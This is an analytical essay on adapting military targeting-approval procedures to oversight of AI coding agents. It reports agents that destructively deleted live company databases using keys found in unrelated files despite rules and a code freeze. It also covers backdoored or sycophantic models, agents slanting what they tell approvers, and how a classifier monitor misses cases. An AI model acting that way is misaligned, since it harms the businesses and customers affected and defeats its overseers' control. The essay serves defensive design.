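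A review before deployment won't catch everything. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that someone could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but changes its behavior when a particular trigger appears. They also describe models that give users the answers they want, for example by understating civilian harm when an accurate estimate would impede the mission. Researchers have seen such failures in experiments, though not necessarily in military systems. During a war, a command could check for biased estimates by giving the model the same target twice, once with a note that the general is eager to strike and once without, and comparing the results.

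The proposal to review every AI-generated target at every stage would change daily practice the most. In the earlier example, 20 reviewers had 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. If those minutes have to cover vetting, validation, the estimate of civilian harm and final approval, each stage gets 3.6 minutes. Giving every stage the full 14.4 minutes would require 80 reviewers or a list cut to 250 targets a day. The rule would in effect limit how fast a command could approve targets, and for planned strikes that may be its main benefit.

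## Applying strike procedures to AI agents outside war

AI agents outside war can also do serious harm faster than anyone can review their actions. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and payments.

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software where mistakes shouldn't affect customers. It hit a problem with a login credential and, without asking, tried to fix it by deleting some storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. That storage held the live database, so some rental firms had no record of bookings when customers arrived to pick up their cars.

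The agent deleted the storage using a token, a kind of digital key, that it had found in an unrelated file. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account of the incident. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offers narrower ones. Customers who deleted storage through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but commands sent directly by a program deleted it immediately. Railway has since recovered the data and added the 48-hour delay to direct commands.

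Most of these failures have military counterparts. The agent mistook a live system for a test system, much as planners in 1999 mistook the Chinese embassy for another building. PocketOS had written safety rules into the agent's configuration, but nothing enforced them, and nobody had to approve the deletion.

Some developers now sort their agents' actions by risk and require more approval for the riskier ones. The step-by-step comparison below with the targeting cycle goes further and is original analysis, not an established standard.

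### How one company approves its agent's actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a three-tier system for the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In the first tier, the agent acts without any check when it reads or searches files or runs specific commands the user has allowed. In the second, it can edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review and reverse those edits later. Everything else, including commands that reach outside the project, goes to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks each action. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person has to decide.

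Like a casualty threshold, this system lets a lower authority approve most actions and sends a few to someone higher. But the lower authority is a program, and which actions go higher depends mainly on what they can affect and whether anyone can reverse them, not on a numerical estimate of harm.

Claude Code used to ask the user to approve each risky action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests. Since most requests were presumably harmless, that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran a version of the planted-error test. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6 percent of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89 percent. Testers blocked about 17 percent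 early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

The published counts also suggest that the testers would have added little to the classifier. It missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

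Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a mistake than an ordinary user. A database manager who gets one deletion request a month may read it much more carefully than a tester reads a fiftieth prompt. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual actions. They may reject many plans because they prefer a different approach, but they at least seem to read them. That is a reason to ask people for a few large decisions instead of hundreds of small ones.

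In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the classifier missed 17 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up some work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the history of that work.

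Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Some users make a similar distinction. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the classifier approve every action when the agent works on his own code, but reviews each action himself when the work affects other teams.

### A deletion, step by step

Suppose a ferry company asks an agent to fix a login error in its test system. The agent proposes deleting a database it has classified as old test data. The company has adapted the strike procedure for such requests. The figures below are invented.

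The company first confirms which database the agent's command would delete. Ordinary software, not the agent, looks up the database's permanent identifier, its owner and the last time anyone used it. The name isn't enough, because staff may have put "bookings-test" into live use years ago without renaming it. A database that the ticket website wrote to a minute ago is live. The software checks the identifier again immediately before any deletion, in case the command points to a different database from the one staff checked.

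The next check is the do-not-touch list. Unlike a military no-strike list, a company's list of its own databases can be fairly complete, so the company can protect every database by default and require the owner to remove the protection before anyone can delete it. The storage service should refuse to delete anything on the list, whichever key the agent uses, and the agent should have no way to edit the list. In most cases this check would stop the request. But suppose the owner removed the protection last year, when the company planned to replace the database, and then forgot about it.

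The company now estimates the harm. As in collateral damage estimation, it can stop early if nothing valuable is within reach, but this database is in use. It holds 400,000 records, and 5,000 of them are new or have changed since last night's backup. About 3,000 passengers are travelling today, and restoring the backup would take six hours, during which staff couldn't check anyone's ticket. If the backup works, the company permanently loses the 5,000 recent changes. If it doesn't, all 400,000 records are gone. With a 10 percent chance that the backup fails, the expected permanent loss is:

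0.9 × 5,000 + 0.1 × 400,000 = 44,500 records

About nine-tenths of that comes from the chance that the backup fails, so the company would learn more from testing the backup than from refining the rest of the estimate. After an agent deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, an online course provider, the provider's owner added backups, daily restore tests and deletion protection but didn't change the agent, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. The backup also has to be out of reach of the command that deletes the original. PocketOS's founder said the deletion there had also erased the company's backups, while Railway said it had only made them look unavailable.

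The company then looks for a safer method, as weaponeers look for a smaller bomb or a different fuze. A trial run could list what the command would delete without deleting it. Staff could make a fresh backup and restore it on another machine, or cut off access to the database for a week to see whether anyone still needs it. They could also schedule the deletion with a period in which it can be undone. The best alternative may be to delete nothing, since deleting a database is an unusual way to fix a login error. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that when PocketOS's founder asked the agent what had happened, it wrote that it should have asked first or "found a non-destructive solution".

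A company can do much better than an armed force at this step, because some of an AI agent's actions can be undone and a bombing can't. Abdelwahab summarises Railway's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". But an undo period doesn't help when an agent sends a payment to a fraudster or publishes a password, so these actions need approval beforehand.

If the agent still recommends deletion, the company compares the estimated loss with its approval thresholds. Any permanent loss of live records needs the database owner's approval, and a possible loss of more than 10,000 records also needs a second person's. The company should use the larger estimate of 400,000 until somebody has tested the backup. Otherwise it could avoid the second approval by assuming that the backup works.

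A scale from Anthropic could provide a threshold for many kinds of action. It runs from 0, for a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7. But Anthropic used the scale to grade sessions afterwards, which doesn't show that anyone can reliably score an action before it happens.

The deletion request then goes to the owner of the bookings database, who knows that passengers depend on it, rather than to the developer who wants the login error fixed. If the owner doesn't answer, the agent postpones the deletion. Deletions are hardly ever urgent enough to justify an exception. Even in a real emergency, such as a cyberattack in progress, an agent can usually respond by disconnecting a machine, which people can reverse.

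Whatever the owner decides, the system saves the command, the facts on the owner's screen and the decision. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for this record. PocketOS's agent wrote "I guessed instead of verifying", but a language model produces such text in response to a question, and it may not describe what caused the action.

Finally, someone outside the team reviews a random sample of deletions. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, wants records of military AI to support "independent review, not just internal record keeping". The same standard would help the ferry company's customers and insurers, who have more reason than its managers to look for unreported losses.

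### What each step needs

Each part of this procedure depends on something that the company may not have.

| Step | What it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | A permanent identifier, from a source other than the agent | Live and test systems share names or keys |
| Do-not-touch list | A complete inventory, enforced by the storage service | Staff set up a database without registering it |
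| Harm estimate | Tested backups and data on past losses | Nobody knows which other programs use the data |
| Safer means | A way to rehearse or reverse the action | The action sends money or information outside the company |
| Threshold | A running total of related actions | Many small losses each stay below the limit |
| Approval | An informed person with the time and authority to refuse | Requests arrive faster than anyone can read them |
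| Record and review | Logs that the agent can't edit | Harm appears only months later |

The harm estimate is the hardest part to copy, because companies have no tested equivalent of the military's weapon tables. Two bombs of the same type have much the same effect, but deleting 400,000 records might go unnoticed at one company and put another out of business, depending on who needs the records and when. The ferry company could build a small table by deleting parts of copies of its systems and seeing what stops working. This would be much harder for an agent that trades shares or controls a water supply, because part of the harm comes from how other people react.

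The volume of actions is also a problem. If 200 agents each take 500 actions a day, they take 100,000 in total, and sending only 5 percent of those to people would produce 5,000 requests. An automatic filter therefore has to make most of the decisions. In Anthropic's test on ordinary work, its classifier blocked only 0.4 percent of harmless actions. But if ten of the 100,000 daily actions are dangerous, the classifier will block about eight of them along with about 400 harmless ones. If every block went to a person, only 2 percent of the requests would involve a dangerous action, and the person would soon learn to click "approve".

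Anthropic reduces this load by returning a blocked action to the agent, which usually finds a safer way to continue. The company had good reason to reduce interruptions, because a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were starting in a mode that skips the checks. If an approval step annoys people enough that they switch it off, the system may be less protected than it would be with a lighter step that they leave on.

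Harm can also build up through small steps. An agent might delete an old backup in March to save space and the original data in June, and each deletion could look harmless to someone who reviewed only that one. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to avoid the limit. A running total, like a daily limit on predicted casualties, helps when the steps are close together, but these deletions are months apart. A better rule would apply to the state of the company's systems, for example that at least two working copies of every booking must always exist. The storage service could then refuse the second deletion however long ago the first one was.

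### An agent can influence its approver

Unlike a bomb, an AI agent may influence the person who approves its actions. It can choose which facts to mention, describe a live database as "unused test data", and make refusal sound unreasonable. If the agent also estimates the harm and drafts the record, it does work that strike procedures divide among the intelligence analyst, the weaponeer and the lawyer.

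An agent whose training rewarded finished tasks or satisfied users may have learned to present its plans favourably, even if it isn't plotting against anyone. Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry that military software may give commanders the answers they want, and this worry applies equally to an agent whose user is impatient to finish. People who propose strikes can be persuasive too, but an armed force can at least assign the estimate to someone else.

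Companies can separate these roles as well. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read. When Anthropic included the explanations and documents, the classifier did worse on cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. But without that material, the classifier can't always determine whether the agent found a database name in a reliable source or made it up.

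The ferry company should therefore have separate software look up the identifier, the owner and the last use. The owner could see those facts and record a preliminary decision before reading the agent's argument for deletion. A second AI model could help check the argument, although a model from the same developer may share some of the agent's mistakes. The agent could still persuade the owner, but the owner would have a basis for refusing that doesn't depend on the agent.

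### Approval on paper and approval by design

Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a coding company, deleted another live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur testing the agent, wrote that a "code and action freeze" had been in force. The freeze was supposed to prevent any change to live systems, but it didn't block the agent's commands.

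American rules for nuclear weapons combine such instructions with physical barriers. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* calls the two-person rule the most important aspect of procedural security. At least two people who have passed reliability checks must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. Both must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorised, so a guard who watches without understanding the task wouldn't qualify.

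The two-person rule relies on people to follow it, whereas a permissive action link is a device that prevents anyone from arming or launching the weapon without the correct code. US Air Force doctrine mentions the link as a mechanical system and the two-person concept as a way to monitor personnel. Modern warheads also have switches that isolate the parts needed for a detonation. One opens only after it receives a unique signal that shows human intent. Designers are not allowed to store that signal in the weapon, so a person has to enter it.

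The principle is easy to apply to AI agents. An agent shouldn't hold the key to an action that needs someone else's approval, or be able to find the key in a file. At the ferry company, the storage service could delete a database only after approval from two staff accounts that the agent can't use. Each approval would cover one database and expire after ten minutes. The agent could still propose a deletion, but it couldn't carry one out alone, even if it misread an instruction or convinced itself that the deletion was justified.

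Nuclear controls also show that a lock can't prevent bad decisions by the people authorised to open it. Only the president has the authority to order the use of American nuclear weapons, and the codes help to ensure that an order is authorised, but they don't test whether it is wise. Similarly, if the ferry company's two employees both wrongly believe that the database holds old test data, their approvals will unlock it. Such controls also take a lot of time and staff. The United States accepts this for nuclear weapons, but a company could use such controls for only a small number of actions.

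*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately verify a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. These systems recognise people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a street camera with a database.

The requirement doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply to such systems from 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect in late July postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, generally exempts systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly. Even without such changes, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

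The second check isn't required in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so this exception may remove the check where people need it most.

Even where the two-person rule applies, it could become a formality. Recital 73 of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory text, allows one of the two people to be the system's operator and suggests that automatic log entries may be enough to record their checks. Two colleagues could therefore look at the same pair of photographs a few seconds apart, and the log would show two checks. The supplier may build the safeguard into the software or leave it to the user. Only a built-in version would resemble a permissive action link, for example by withholding a matched person's name until both people had entered their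 own judgment.

### Can human oversight make matters worse?

Making an approval requirement harder to bypass doesn't answer critics who think that approval by a person is the wrong safeguard. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on such oversight, and argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies expect. Police officers in London, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Requiring approval from a second officer wouldn't help much if that officer were equally overconfident in the system.

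His other argument is that an ineffective check makes a bad system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, as long as the judges kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green finds this contradictory. If the scores never change a sentence, there is no reason to use them, and if they change sentences, the court should have asked whether they were good enough. Judges' discretion was a weak safeguard, because studies have found that judges often override such programs to detain more people, and treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

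A related objection, made in *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), is that the human operator of an automated system protects the system by absorbing the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash. Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. Operators wrongly shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in an important tank, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

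The ferry company could easily create such a crumple zone. If an employee approves 60 harmless requests and then a disastrous deletion, the manager who gave the agent access to live data can blame the employee, whose name is in the log.

Both objections have good but incomplete replies. Much of Green's evidence comes from people judging uncertain predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, who may never find out whether they were right. A database owner, by contrast, can check in a minute whether the ticket website is using a database. But Anthropic's testers approved clearly dangerous commands, so an easy check isn't enough if people have stopped paying attention. Human approval is most likely to work when requests are rare and the approver knows something the software doesn't.

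Green would also keep people involved. He proposes that a government agency first justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it, and then get approval from the public or an elected body. The ferry company could similarly decide, before the agent starts work, whether the agent needs the power to delete live data. It almost certainly doesn't need that power to fix login errors. If managers find a reason to grant it, they should have to show that the people approving deletions catch most planted errors. This would move the main decision from a tired employee to managers with more time and control.

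Green also argues that even perfect oversight could legitimise a system that shouldn't exist, such as one that expands surveillance. That is true, and a better approval screen wouldn't solve the problem, because reviewing each action only helps to decide whether that action is right. Somebody else has to ask whether the agent should have the job.

The best reply to Elish is that operators are sometimes at fault, and we can tell when. Devitt argues that people deserve moral blame only if they understood the situation, could intervene and were free to decide for themselves. People who lacked information can still be to blame if they kept themselves ignorant. An employee who never opened the page showing that a database is live might therefore deserve some blame, while one whose screen showed only the agent's description would not.

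Before a company makes anyone responsible for approvals, it can check that the screen shows independent facts, that pressing "refuse" really stops the deletion, and that nobody suffers for pressing it. If any of these conditions is missing, the fault lies mainly with whoever set up the process. The log should therefore also name the person who gave the agent its access and the person who set the threshold, so that investigators can look beyond the employee who clicked "approve".
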